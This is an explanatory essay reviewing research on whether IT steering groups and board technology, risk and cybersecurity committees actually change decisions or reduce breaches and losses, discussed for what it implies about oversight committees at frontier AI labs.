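# What IT governance research predicts about oversight of frontier AI development

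## What would it mean for an oversight committee to change a technology risk?

IT governance is the allocation of rights to make decisions about an organisation's technology, and of responsibility for checking those decisions. In most large companies, committees hold some of both. Committees of managers set priorities among technology projects and follow their progress, while committees of company directors oversee the managers. *An Evaluation of Data Processing Steering Committees* (Drury, 1984) tested statistically what companies gained from the management committees. Researchers still disagree about whether such committees change what happens or mostly approve what management brings them.

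Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built similar bodies. OpenAI, for example, has an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and its nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee that can order a halt to a model release. When a retailer's ordering system fails, the retailer bears most of the loss, but a failure at a frontier lab can harm people with no connection to the company. It therefore matters a good deal whether these committees reduce risk or only discuss it.

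### Boards, board committees and steering groups

A board of directors is the group legally in charge of a company. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which applies to many large American companies, requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, the board directs the hired executives who manage the company. Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025), a yearly count by an executive-search firm, reports that boards in the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies) have an average of 10.7 directors, and that 86% of directors are independent under stock exchange rules. These boards met an average of 7.1 times in the year, down from 8.1 in 2015, so they have little time for any single project.

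Boards therefore hand work to committees of their own members. Delaware law lets a board give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of the board's powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or to approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. The same law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and a director can do so without testing any technical claim.

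The New York Stock Exchange requires boards to have three committees, for audit, pay and nominations, and the average S&P 500 board has 4.1. According to Spencer Stuart, 18% of these boards had a science and technology committee in 2025, twice the share in 2015. The share is 45% among healthcare companies and 20% among information technology companies, so many of these committees probably oversee laboratory research more than computer systems. Only 11% of boards have a risk committee, and most of those are in finance. Elsewhere, according to Tonello's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, risk is usually overseen by the audit committee, whose main job is checking the accounts.

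A steering group, which many studies call a steering committee, is a lower-level committee of managers from several departments that sets priorities for technology work and reviews its progress. The US bank regulators' guidance page *Board of Directors / Steering Committee* describes a typical one. Its members come from senior management, the IT department and the main departments that use the systems, and each can make decisions for their own area. Risk management staff attend only as advisers. The group reports to the board on major projects so that directors can make decisions about them without getting involved in routine operations.

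A board-level committee can have weaker powers than a committee of managers. The IT Governance Institute's *Board Briefing on IT Governance* (2003) compares a steering committee with a board-level "IT strategy committee." The managers on the steering committee decide how much the company spends on IT, approve project plans and budgets, and re-examine the business case as a project proceeds. The directors on the strategy committee advise but make no final decisions, and the model charter has them report findings and recommendations to the full board. Delaware law would allow a board to give this committee much stronger powers, so anyone who wants to know what a particular committee can stop has to read its charter.

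### Why separate managing from checking?

The usual justification for oversight comes from economics. Ma and Shleifer (2025) explain in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that the analysis of corporate governance starts from the fact that the people who control a large company are mostly not its owners. Managers may then enrich themselves, work too little, or expand the company more than shareholders want.

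Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why organisations with this defect survive at all. They began by splitting a decision into four steps:

- Initiation: someone proposes a use of resources, for instance a new payments system.
- Ratification: someone chooses which proposals will go ahead.
- Implementation: someone carries out the chosen proposals.
- Monitoring: someone measures how well the people responsible have performed, and rewards them accordingly.

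The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

They argue that people who manage decisions without bearing much of the financial result will tend to serve their own interests. A small firm can avoid this by making the manager the owner. A large firm can't, because the knowledge that good decisions need is scattered among many employees and is hard to pass on, so the firm has to delegate decisions to the people who have it. The sums at risk are also too large for a few owners, so ownership spreads among thousands of shareholders who are in no position to check those decisions. A large firm therefore has to make sure that nobody has sole power both to manage a decision and to control it. Accountants follow the same rule when they don't let the clerk who sends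 out bills handle customers' payments. At the top of the organisation, the controller is the board, which can hire, fire and pay the chief executive and which ratifies and monitors the most important decisions.

Fama and Jensen thus treat ratification as a real exercise of control, because the choice could have gone the other way. Critics of committees use the word more harshly, to mean approving a management proposal without testing or changing it. From here on, "ratify" has the critics' meaning.

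A steering group fits the scheme awkwardly because the people who propose a project help to approve it. The IT Governance Institute puts the "sponsoring executive" on the group, along with the chief information officer and the main users. Colleagues from other departments reduce the proposers' influence but don't remove it. Boards are further from the work, but Fama and Jensen expected a board's most influential members to be the company's own managers, because they know the most, and thought it natural for those managers to nominate the outside directors. They relied on reputation to keep outside directors honest, because most are executives or decision-makers elsewhere and lose standing when control visibly breaks down.

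That explains why a director might want to check a technical plan, but not how they would recognise a bad one. Fama and Jensen's evidence is that organisations built this way are widespread and survive in competition. Where disasters are rare, survival is weak evidence that a check works, since a company can go for years with a worthless one before anything exposes it. The theory is also about protecting "residual claimants", those entitled to whatever is left once the company has paid everyone else. In a large company these are the shareholders, and the theory does not cover harm to bystanders.

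### When does a board need a technology committee?

*Information Technology and the Board of Directors* (Nolan and McFarlan, 2005) gives the best-known practical answer. It places companies on a grid with two axes and four cells, or modes. One axis is how far the company depends on its systems running cheaply, securely and without interruption ("defensive" IT). The other is how far it depends on new technology for its competitive edge ("offensive" IT).

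| Mode | If systems fail | New technology | Who should oversee IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeated interruptions of up to 12 hours do no serious harm | Mostly maintenance | Audit committee |
| Factory | The company loses business within a minute | Mostly maintenance | Audit committee, with an IT expert's help |
| Turnaround | Repeated interruptions of up to 12 hours do no serious harm | New systems should transform the business; IT takes over half of capital spending | Separate IT committee |
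| Strategic | The company loses business within a minute | New systems should transform the business | Separate IT committee with an expert in the chair |

Nolan and McFarlan use the clothing company Zara as their example of support mode. American Airlines was in turnaround mode while it built its SABRE reservation system, and moved to factory mode once it could not fly without the system. They think a board-level IT committee would be a waste of time for some businesses, such as consulting firms and book publishers, and they advise against one at any company whose leaders do not understand why they need it. Where a committee is worth having, they want it to include independent directors and at least one IT expert, whose job is to challenge the company's settled thinking.

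The grid assigns a separate committee to companies with ambitious plans for technology, but danger alone does not qualify a company for one. One example given for factory mode is a large medical centre where a system failure would put patients' lives at risk. Its audit committee handled this risk by ordering an expensive review of security and disaster recovery, which may well have been enough. But the grid ranks companies by how technology can affect the business, and gives no special treatment to those whose systems endanger other people.

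Nolan and McFarlan draw on four decades of observing hundreds of firms to report that those with a good committee tend to keep costly projects under control. Their advice is informed and could be right, but it is untested, and they don't compare these firms with similar ones that lack such a committee.

### Four kinds of evidence that a committee mattered

Oversight is substantive when the people doing it can judge the evidence independently and change the decision. With symbolic oversight, a committee still hears reports and asks questions, so it looks much the same from outside, but it could not detect or correct a bad decision. Four kinds of evidence can help show which kind of oversight a company has, and some are much stronger than others.

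Evidence of activity, such as the committee meeting and asking questions, is the weakest kind and the easiest to collect. US bank examiners following the procedures in *Appendix A* of the regulators' booklet on IT management check who belongs to the relevant committees, whether these meet regularly, and whether the minutes show senior managers supporting and supervising IT. A bank with purely symbolic oversight could pass all three checks.

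Evidence of information, meaning that the committee learned something it would not otherwise have known, is better. The medical centre's audit committee presumably learned something from the review it ordered. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), a study of the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, describes the opposite case. One chief executive regularly reported operating figures to the board until they became bad enough, then stopped. A board that depends on management for its facts can stop receiving them when they matter.

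The next kind of evidence is that the committee caused a project to be changed, delayed or stopped. In two of the Israeli companies, the board had the relevant information and objected that the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded a new budget with deep cuts. The other approved the original budget after the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, so its objection did not change the decision.

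The strongest evidence that a committee changed a risk is that losses fell compared with those of similar organisations. Evidence that it changed a decision is weaker, because a committee can also change a decision for the worse or delay an urgent repair. Evidence about losses is hard to get, partly because serious losses are rare. Companies also often create committees after a disaster, so a simple comparison can make a committee look like the cause of the losses that led to its creation, a problem known as reverse causation.

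### The committee that never refuses

Changed decisions seem easy to count, and the counts are low. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach coded 2,459 items from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. When boards voted, they rejected the chief executive's proposal wholly or partly in 2.5% of cases, and in about 1% of cases on business matters. In 99% of cases they had only one option to consider. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The directors' only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

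The directors on these boards did at least one active thing in 63% of meetings, such as asking for more information, taking an initiative or departing from the chief executive's proposal. They also forced out at least two chief executives whose departures looked voluntary from outside. Ministers had appointed directors to these companies, and the study is about boards in general, so the exact percentages may not apply to technology committees elsewhere, but such figures are hard to interpret there too. A manager who expects a refusal has every reason to repair or drop a weak plan before the meeting. If all managers do this well, a demanding committee will approve everything it sees, and its voting record will match that of a committee that never reads the papers. Fama and Jensen leaned towards the more favourable interpretation. They expected that a chief executive who seems to dominate a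 company has more often learned to work with its controls than managed to suppress them, but they did not measure this.

Better records can reveal influence that an approval rate misses. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules on US government requests to conduct surveillance, and in 2013 Lawfare, a website on national security law, put its approval rate at over 99%. The presiding judge explained in FISC's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that this rate doesn't reflect applications the government altered or withheld before a ruling, often after signs that a judge would reject them. When the court began to count, it found that 24.4% of matters over three months had involved substantive changes following its inquiries or actions. The figure is approximate because most of these exchanges are informal.

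Later statistics cover more of this earlier stage. For 2025, the US Department of Justice cites a count of 157 proposed orders granted, 82 modified, 15 denied in part and three denied in full. The count includes cases where the government withdrew a request after learning that it would fail. Full denials made up about 1% of the total, and all denials and modifications together made up 39%. The court was clearly active, though these figures don't measure whether its changes were right. It also has an advantage over most company committees because its judges do not work for the applicant.

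A company could keep the same sort of record. Dated drafts would show whether proposals changed after committee members commented on them. A list of withdrawn proposals, with reasons, would show which ones never reached the agenda because people expected the committee to review them. Minutes alone will not be enough. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had a record of everything said in the boardroom, but not of what directors and chief executives said to each other outside it.

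Another sign is how managers respond to spending limits. Where only projects above a certain cost go to the committee, managers who take it seriously should prepare those projects more carefully than the ones just below the limit. Some may split a large project in two to stay under the limit, which would at least show that they expect the review to be a burden. The most telling comparison is between the failure rates of approved projects and unreviewed projects of similar size and difficulty. Approved projects should fail less often if managers really do withdraw their weak plans, and an equal failure rate would mean that weak plans are getting through.

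## Do cross-functional steering groups improve technology decisions?

Researchers have studied steering groups since the early 1980s, and most have found that companies with such groups plan their technology more carefully. Few have checked whether those companies also have fewer failed projects, outages or security breaches.

McGrath and Whitty (2013), in *Do steering committees and boards constitute good project governance?*, trace the first steering groups to a period when small, cheap computers were spreading through companies and the managers of central computing departments were losing influence. The committees were meant to get those managers the attention of senior executives and give the departments that used the computers a say over new systems, rather than to reduce danger. Richard Nolan, who later drew up the grid of IT modes with McFarlan, admitted in 1982 that management by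 committee had a bad name, but he still thought a committee of executives was the most efficient way to fit a company's systems to its strategy.

Drury's 1984 study examined which kinds of steering group bring benefits. It compared groups by the rank of the chair, the balance of departments, how often they met, where agenda items came from, and whether members reached decisions by agreement or had them imposed by the chair or IT department. Some of these features increased the benefits and others did not. Drury also warned of an important difference between committees that give guidance and those that make decisions. According to McGrath and Whitty, later researchers mostly ignored this warning, so their results often mix the two.

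### Better planning and different projects

The evidence on steering groups is most consistent for planning. *The relationship of MIS steering committees to size of firm* (Doll and Torkzadeh, 1987) surveyed directors of management information systems (MIS) and found that firms with a steering group planned their systems more formally and systematically. Some of these links were stronger in large firms, perhaps because department heads in a small firm can settle their priorities informally.

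Steering groups also seem to choose different projects. McKeen and Guimaraes (1985), in *Selecting MIS projects by steering committee*, analysed 92 projects from 32 organisations and found that projects selected by steering groups differed significantly from those selected in other ways. This comes closer than most of the surveys to showing that a committee changed a decision. But organisations with steering groups may have had different projects to choose from, and different choices are not necessarily safer.

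Having the chief executive on the committee appears to raise the standing of technology more than its budget. In *Impact of the CEO's Participation on Information Systems Steering Committees*, Raghunathan (1992) surveyed information systems managers. Their answers linked the chief executive's membership to better alignment with company plans and greater perceived importance for their work, but not to more resources, the most concrete thing the survey asked about.

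Later studies looked beyond planning. *The Effects of MIS Steering Committees on Information Technology Management Sophistication* (Karimi, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, 2000) found that firms with steering groups had more sophisticated IT management, and that its character varied with the groups' roles. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Information Technology Governance Effectiveness* (Prasad, Heales and Green, 2009) found that firms with more effective governance through steering groups had stronger IT capabilities. Stronger capabilities were associated with better internal processes, which were in turn associated with better customer service and overall performance. These are all correlations, so good management in general could explain the whole pattern. The 2009 study also started from how effective the groups' work was, which makes the association with better results less surprising.

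*IT Governance Practices in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Huang, Zmud and Price, 2009) closely examined three organisations with between 182 and 360 employees. A drug manufacturer had a committee of department managers that advised the chief information officer. A healthcare company had a committee of its four top executives, and an agricultural research foundation had no committee, only informal talks between the chief information officer and the division heads. Managers at the drug manufacturer rated its use of IT 4.3 out of 5 for efficiency and named five areas where it was using IT well. Those at the healthcare company gave a rating of 3.2 and named three areas, while those at the foundation gave 3.3 and named two. The healthcare managers had the most ideas for future uses of IT.

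Huang and colleagues conclude that a formal committee helps, that department managers on it improve current uses of IT, and that top executives on it improve planning for new ones. These are reasonable guesses, but on efficiency the healthcare company did no better than the foundation, which had no committee. The drug manufacturer also belonged to an international group with global IT standards, and it explained its IT policies to staff through more channels than the other two did. Three organisations are too few to separate these causes. A follow-up article, *Influencing the effectiveness of IT governance practices through steering committees* (Huang, Zmud and Price, 2010), presents the conclusions as propositions for future research.

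Together, these studies give fair support to the idea that steering groups help departments coordinate. Managers who meet regularly to rank projects will probably produce a clearer plan than those who never meet, and little in the research contradicts this.

### Who should hold the decision rights?

Instead of using a steering group, a company can leave decisions about technology to a central IT office or to individual departments. Huang and colleagues summarise the usual trade-off. Central decisions bring shared systems and lower costs but are slow and can overlook local needs, while departments that decide for themselves act faster but duplicate each other's work. Many companies centralise some decisions and leave others to departments.

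The best-known research on these choices is Peter Weill and Jeanne Ross's 2004 survey of chief information officers at 256 enterprises in 23 countries, which Ali (2006) describes in *Effective Information Technology Governance Mechanisms*. Firms with superior IT governance had profits 25% higher than firms with poor governance and similar strategic aims. Profit is a more objective measure than a manager's opinion, but the survey compared good and bad governance as a whole. Weill and Ross listed fifteen common governance mechanisms, including several kinds of committee, but Ali points out that they did not test how each one related to effectiveness. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the 25% is due to steering groups, or whether profitable firms just have more time and money for governance.

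In later work that Huang and colleagues cite, Weill and Ross linked a committee's membership to its aims. Committees of top executives tend to emphasise standard systems and efficiency, committees of operating managers try to improve day-to-day performance, and committees that combine business and IT managers try to get the most from existing assets. These aims are worthwhile, but a committee could achieve any of them without making a dangerous system safer.

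### When one person rates both the committee and the result

Most of this evidence comes from people assessing the organisations they work in. Ali's own survey shows the weakness of this method especially well. Members of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, rated six features of IT governance on seven-point scales: a board-level strategy committee, a steering group, senior managers' involvement, performance measurement, a culture of compliance, and communication. The same auditors also rated the overall effectiveness of IT governance. The six ratings accounted for 71.5% of the variation in the overall rating, which is suspiciously high given how complicated it is to run a large organisation's technology.

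Communication and culture had by far the strongest links to the overall rating. With the other five ratings held constant, each extra point for the steering group went with an overall rating 0.11 points lower. This could easily be noise, since chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 9% of the time. An earlier survey of 80 auditors in Queensland found a positive link. Ali suggests that respondents may have confused the steering group with the strategy committee. The earlier survey also did not measure communication, so steering groups may have looked useful in it because they tended to exist where communication was good.

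Two other studies also give mixed or negative results. Ali and Green (2006), in *Effective Information Technology Governance Mechanisms in Public Sectors*, tested four mechanisms and found that only two, strategy committees and communication, were significantly linked to effectiveness. *Information Technology Governance Mechanisms and Audit Technology Performance in Malaysia* found no significant relationship between steering groups and how well technology performed in internal audit.

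| Study | Source of the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Doll and Torkzadeh | 456 MIS directors | How formal and systematic planning was |
| Karimi and colleagues | 213 IT managers in financial services | Sophistication of IT management |
| Prasad and colleagues | Survey of 216 firms | IT capabilities, processes, customer service and firm performance |
| Ali | 176 auditors in Australia | Overall effectiveness of IT governance |
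| Ali and Green | 54 ISACA members in the Australian public sector | Overall effectiveness of IT governance |

None of these outcomes is a count of incidents or a sum of money lost. When the same person rates both the committee and the result, the two ratings can also correlate even if the committee does nothing. Suppose each respondent has a general opinion of the company's technology, *g*, that affects every answer. The committee's rating is *c* + *g* and the result's rating is *r* + *g*, where *c* is the true quality of the committee and *r* is the true quality of the result. If *c*, *r* and *g* are unrelated and *g* accounts for 30% of the variance in each rating, *g* alone will give the two ratings a correlation of 0.3.

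Researchers call this common method bias, and a larger survey does not remove it. With 213 respondents, a correlation of 0.3 is easily statistically significant by the usual tests, so a big sample only makes the false result look more certain. Managers who helped set up a committee may also have reasons to speak well of it. Auditors have less reason to do so, but in Ali's survey the same auditor still supplied both ratings. Ali acknowledges that auditors' perceptions are weaker evidence than direct, objective measures.

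One remedy is to ask different people about governance and about results. Huang and colleagues relied on the chief information officers to describe governance and on other managers to assess results, although the chief information officers also suggested which managers to interview.

Murphy, Lyytinen and Somers (2018), in *A Socio-Technical Model for Project-Based Executive IT Governance*, tried a statistical remedy. They interviewed 30 executives who had served on steering groups, then surveyed 164 groups that oversaw large business systems. Their questionnaire included a "marker" variable. A marker is usually something with no expected connection to the subject, so any correlation with it suggests a general habit of answering high or low. They compared their estimates with and without the marker. This check can detect a respondent who gives everything high scores, but it may miss one who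 believes specifically that good committees produce good projects.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that steering groups do better when they adapt to a project than when they follow a fixed routine. They define success partly as finishing on time, within budget and with a working system. This measure is closer to real losses than "sophistication" is, though it still relies on survey answers. Before the study, they searched eleven leading journals and several databases for research on steering groups and found only a few substantial articles, along with a lot of practical advice about whom to invite and how often to meet.

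### Do steering committees steer?

Surveys that compare companies with and without a steering committee assume that the name means roughly the same thing everywhere. McGrath and Whitty (2018), in *Do Steering Committees really steer?*, interviewed 21 experienced managers from seven organisations in Queensland, Australia, and found that it doesn't. They identified six confusions:

- Whether a project needs a committee at all. One interviewee counted 25 committees overseeing a single organisation's IT.
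- Responsibility and accountability. A committee can have a duty to do a task, but people disagree about whether it can be answerable for the result.
- Deciding and authorising. A committee can settle on the best option without having the power to put it into effect.
- Deciding and advising. Some people assume that any committee with "steering" in its name makes decisions.
- Steering committees and boards. Calling a project committee a "board" suggests powers like those of company directors, which it usually lacks.
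- Democratic and hierarchical power. A committee that votes can undercut the managers who are formally in charge.

The interviewees differed more in how they described project committees than in how the committees worked. One manager insisted that the committees made decisions, then explained that they did not vote and that the chair had the final say. Others described much the same arrangement and called it advisory. One consultant said of such committees, "We like them to feel like they made a decision."

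McGrath and Whitty object to calling a committee "steering" when it cannot authorise its own decisions. If any person or body in the organisation can overrule the committee, they consider it advisory and would rather call it a coordination group. By this test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is correctly called advisory, since it makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

The test is useful but slightly too strict. One interviewee described a steering committee that could not approve some matters itself, but no one else would approve them without its endorsement. That committee can stop a project in practice, whatever its formal status, unlike a committee whose chair can ignore its members.

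It therefore matters who has the final word. PRINCE2, a widely used project-management method, makes one executive both accountable for a project's success and "the ultimate decision maker" on its board. Several interviewees described a similar role for the project's owner. The person who most needs the project to go ahead may then also decide whether it should, which would largely remove Fama and Jensen's separation between managing a decision and controlling it.

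Giving every member a vote creates different problems. McGrath and Whitty's earlier review describes research by Kai Reimers on companies in China installing large business systems. Majority voting allowed managers to block decisions. Where committees worked by consensus, service was more likely to get worse after the switch to the new system, and Reimers argued that departments could use their vetoes selfishly. His study is a rare case of research that connects a steering group's procedure to an operational failure.

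Thomas Lechler and Moshe Cohen concluded in a 2009 study, quoted by McGrath and Whitty, that the presence or absence of a steering committee could not by itself predict whether a project would succeed or fail. McGrath and Whitty also cite a finding that 97% of project managers report to a steering group. If that figure is close to typical, many failed projects must have had one too.

### Evidence from university breaches

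Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, used security breaches as their outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a committee. Across 504 US universities over four years, those with more centralised IT decisions had fewer breaches. The link was stronger at universities with more varied systems, and strongest at public universities and research-intensive ones.

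Reverse causation could easily distort a study like this, since a university that has just had a breach may change how it manages security. Liu and colleagues therefore did not use a year's conditions to explain that same year's breaches. Their result could still reflect other differences, such as better-run universities being both more centralised and more secure. If scattered departments miss more of their own breaches than a central office does, the true benefit of centralisation is larger than the measured one.

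The proposed explanation is mostly about expertise. According to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), the researchers argued that a central office can afford a security specialist, while a single department rarely can. A central office can also warn the whole university when it finds a weakness in one part of it. An earlier version of the research, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), fits this explanation. It found that universities that hired outside security firms were also less likely to suffer a breach, after correcting for differences between universities that chose to outsource and those that didn't.

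Liu and colleagues tested where universities made their IT decisions. They did not test steering groups, so their results are not evidence for committees. A steering group can support central control by getting departments to accept common rules, or weaken it by giving each department a chance to bargain for an exception. Early supporters of steering groups wanted to give computer users more influence, and users often want convenience more than security.

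Testing the steering groups themselves would mean comparing breaches at equally centralised universities with and without them. Researchers would also need to record whether each group could refuse a proposal, because a group that only advises may have a very different effect from one with a veto.

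## Do board technology and risk committees reduce breaches, outages and losses?

Researchers have come closer to this kind of test with board committees than with steering groups. Listed US companies describe their board committees in annual proxy statements, and public databases record many of their security breaches, so researchers can match the two without asking for anyone's opinion. Companies whose boards have a technology committee report more breaches than companies without one, which at first sight looks bad for the committees.

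In *The relationship between board-level technology committees and reported security breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that firms with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in any given year between 2005 and 2014. Most of the difference came from external attacks and from firms with fairly new committees. As a committee became more established, its firm became less likely to suffer a breach.

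Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, found a similar result for the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies, from 2005 to 2013. Of 9,633 firm-years (one company in one year), 127 had a reported breach and 230 had a technology committee. After adjusting for size, debt, profits, industry and several other differences, they estimated that companies with a technology committee had nearly three times the odds of a reported breach.

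This apparently large effect rests on very few events. Technology committees existed in 3.9% of the firm-years with a breach and 2.4% of the others, so only about five of the 127 breaches happened at firms with a committee. If those firms had been breached at the same rate as the others, their 230 firm-years would have produced three breaches. Before any adjustment, the finding amounts to about two extra breaches over nine years, a difference that chance could easily produce.

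In the same study, Haislip and colleagues found no reported breaches among firms that had both a technology committee and a CEO or CFO with an IT background. They took this as some evidence that the combination prevents breaches. This evidence is also weak, because there were at most 40 such firm-years. At a breach rate of 1.3% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no breaches in 40 firm-years even if the combination had no effect.

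Findings like these can also reverse as data accumulate. Haislip and colleagues linked chief executives with an IT background to more reported breaches, but *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, links them to fewer.

As with steering groups, a committee's name doesn't reliably show what it does. Haislip and colleagues looked for committees with "technology" in their names, then confirmed in the proxy statements that they existed. Harrast and Swaney read the charters of 50 technology committees for *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?* (2019) and found that they focus mainly on strategic risk, such as developing the wrong product. Fewer than half of the charters included operational risk, which covers breaches and failures in the systems that run the company. Many of the committees in these samples may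 therefore never have had the job of preventing breaches, and including them would hide any benefit from the ones that did.

### How a useful committee can look harmful

Breach databases contain only the breaches that someone noticed and reported. Haislip and colleagues therefore describe firms with a committee as more likely to "detect and report" breaches, not necessarily more likely to suffer them. A committee might pay for better monitoring, or insist on telling customers about an incident that managers would rather not disclose.

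An invented example shows how much difference this could make:

| | Firms without a committee | Firms with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms that suffer a breach | 40 | 30 |
| Share of breaches reported | 50% | 80% |
| Reported breaches | 20 | 24 |

In this example, the committee lowers the number of breaches by a quarter, but a researcher who sees only the bottom row will conclude that it raises them by a fifth. The ratio of reported breaches is the ratio of actual breaches multiplied by the ratio of the reporting shares, or 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2. Even if firms with a committee reported only two-thirds of their breaches, both groups would report 20, and the committee would seem to have no effect.

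Underreporting can also make committees look effective when they aren't. Suppose committees do nothing for security but make firms more secretive, so that firms report 30% of their breaches instead of 50%. If there were 40 breaches per thousand firms, the firms would report 12 instead of 20, and the committees would appear to have prevented eight.

Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, found that among listed firms breached between 2010 and 2021, those with a technology committee identified breaches more quickly. This is some direct evidence that fits the idea that committees improve detection, which would be a benefit in itself because intruders would have less time to do damage. The results are preliminary, however, and Xu and colleagues have not yet addressed the possibility that well-run companies both create committees and find breaches quickly.

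The sample also can't include breaches that nobody found. If firms without a committee miss more of the well-hidden breaches, which take longest to find, the sample would make those firms look faster at finding breaches than they are and understate the advantage of a committee.

The invented example shows that a higher count of reported breaches is poor evidence against committees, though it doesn't prove that real committees reduce breaches. Outages that customers notice would be a better measure, because a company can't easily leave them out of the count.

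### Committees created after a failure

Reverse causation is another possible explanation, because companies change their oversight after failures. After 110 operational IT failures at listed US financial firms, the firms raised the IT competence of their boards, and they made larger changes where investors had reacted more badly. But the improvement was among the executives on the board, not the outside directors who are there to check management. Chief information officers with board seats were also more likely to leave after a failure, though less so at firms that relied heavily on IT.

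The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* on breaches and audit committee charters describes a similar reaction. Firms that had suffered a breach were more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's duties, and so were firms with a technology committee.

If companies create technology committees for the same reason, new committees will tend to appear around the time of a breach, which is roughly what Higgs and colleagues found. Their results could mean that committees get better at their job with age, since directors may need a few years to learn which questions to ask. They could also mean that firms create committees during unusually bad periods that would have ended anyway, or that new committees order searches that uncover old breaches, leaving fewer to find later.

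Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 70,606 firm-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 confirmed breaches. Simple regressions, which compare firms with one another, linked most of the governance measures to more breaches, but Frank suspects reverse causation. When Frank used fixed effects, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches.

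The simple regression compares breaches at firms with and without a committee, while a regression with fixed effects compares the same firm's breaches in its years with and without one. This removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays constant, such as a famous name that attracts hackers. That is an improvement, because frequent targets probably create more committees and also keep having more breaches than other firms.

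The method doesn't remove reverse causation, though, and can even make it bias the result in the committee's favour. In another invented example, some firms each have a 2% chance of a breach every year. Each firm creates a committee the year after a breach, and the committee does nothing. A researcher compares the five years before each committee with the five years after. Every firm had a breach in at least one of the five earlier years, so the earlier rate is at least 20% a year, while the later rate is 2%. The useless committee appears to have cut breaches by at least 90% because each firm created it just after a breach.

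Real firms don't all react this way, so the distortion in real data would be smaller. But if Frank is right that firms often act after an incident, that is a reason to be careful with both the encouraging and the discouraging result. A more convincing study would compare firms that created a committee after a breach with firms that had a similar breach but created none.

### What investors seem to believe

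Higgs and colleagues used share prices to judge whether a technology committee is worth having. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements don't explain, and found that breaches by outsiders reduced share prices less at firms with such a committee. They interpret the committee as a signal to investors that the firm can detect and respond to breaches.

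*No Rose without a thorn* (2021) found that after 107 operational IT failures at listed US firms, share prices did worse at firms whose boards were more competent in IT. The proposed explanation is that investors had paid more for these firms' shares because they expected good oversight, and that the shares fell further because investors decided after the failure that the board was less effective than they had thought.

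Both findings could be correct, because having a committee differs from having a competent board, and a break-in differs from a system failure. But neither is strong evidence about whether oversight prevents losses. A share price responds to the difference between what happened and what investors expected. If investors already think a company is badly run, a system failure may have little effect on the price. Share prices also reflect harm to customers only where the company will have to pay for it, through lawsuits, fines or lost business.

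### When the law requires a committee

The companies in these comparisons mostly chose their own boards and committees, and the reasons for their choices could also affect how often they are breached. A new law can help researchers because it makes companies change at a time they did not choose. When the EU introduced its General Data Protection Regulation, the boards of US firms with EU users gave cyber risk more attention, and more of these firms assigned it to the board or a board committee. Firms whose boards responded promptly had fewer breaches later. But the boards could still choose how promptly to respond, and a careful company would probably respond early and have fewer breaches anyway.

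US banking law left companies less choice. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee by July 2015. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the whole bank. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

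Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, used the law as a natural experiment and found no evidence that either the committee or the risk officer reduced risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) explains their methods. They used difference-in-differences to test whether risk changed more at banks that had not met the requirement when the law passed than at banks that already had. They also used regression discontinuity to compare banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise much alike.

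The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day. The researchers also looked at extreme losses, the estimated chance of default, the use of derivatives and the amount of bad loans. Altogether they ran 120 versions of the analysis:

- In 3% of them, the committee or risk officer went with significantly lower risk.
- In 14%, it went with significantly higher risk.
- In the other 83%, there was no significant difference.

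Even if the law had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would show a significant reduction about 2.5% of the time, so the 3% is close to what chance alone would produce. The 14% is more than chance would produce in independent tests, but these tests reuse the same banks, so a few unusual banks could affect many of the results. The researchers suggest another possible explanation, that some banks took more risk because they trusted their new oversight.

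An earlier version of the work, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues' *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found strong evidence that banks became less risky after the law passed, but not because of the committees or risk officers. Without a comparison group, a study of the banks that had to create a committee could have wrongly credited the committee with the fall in risk.

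### How much of the selection problem remains?

The legal requirement removes much of the selection problem, because Congress applied it to banks above a certain size and managers who disliked oversight could not opt out. Reverse causation is also less of a concern, since a bank's recent losses did not determine whether the law applied to it.

The main remaining problem is that many large banks already had a risk committee, so the law changed only the banks that didn't. If the banks with the most to gain had already formed committees, the law affected those least likely to benefit. Finding no effect at those banks doesn't show that the committees formed before the law were useless.

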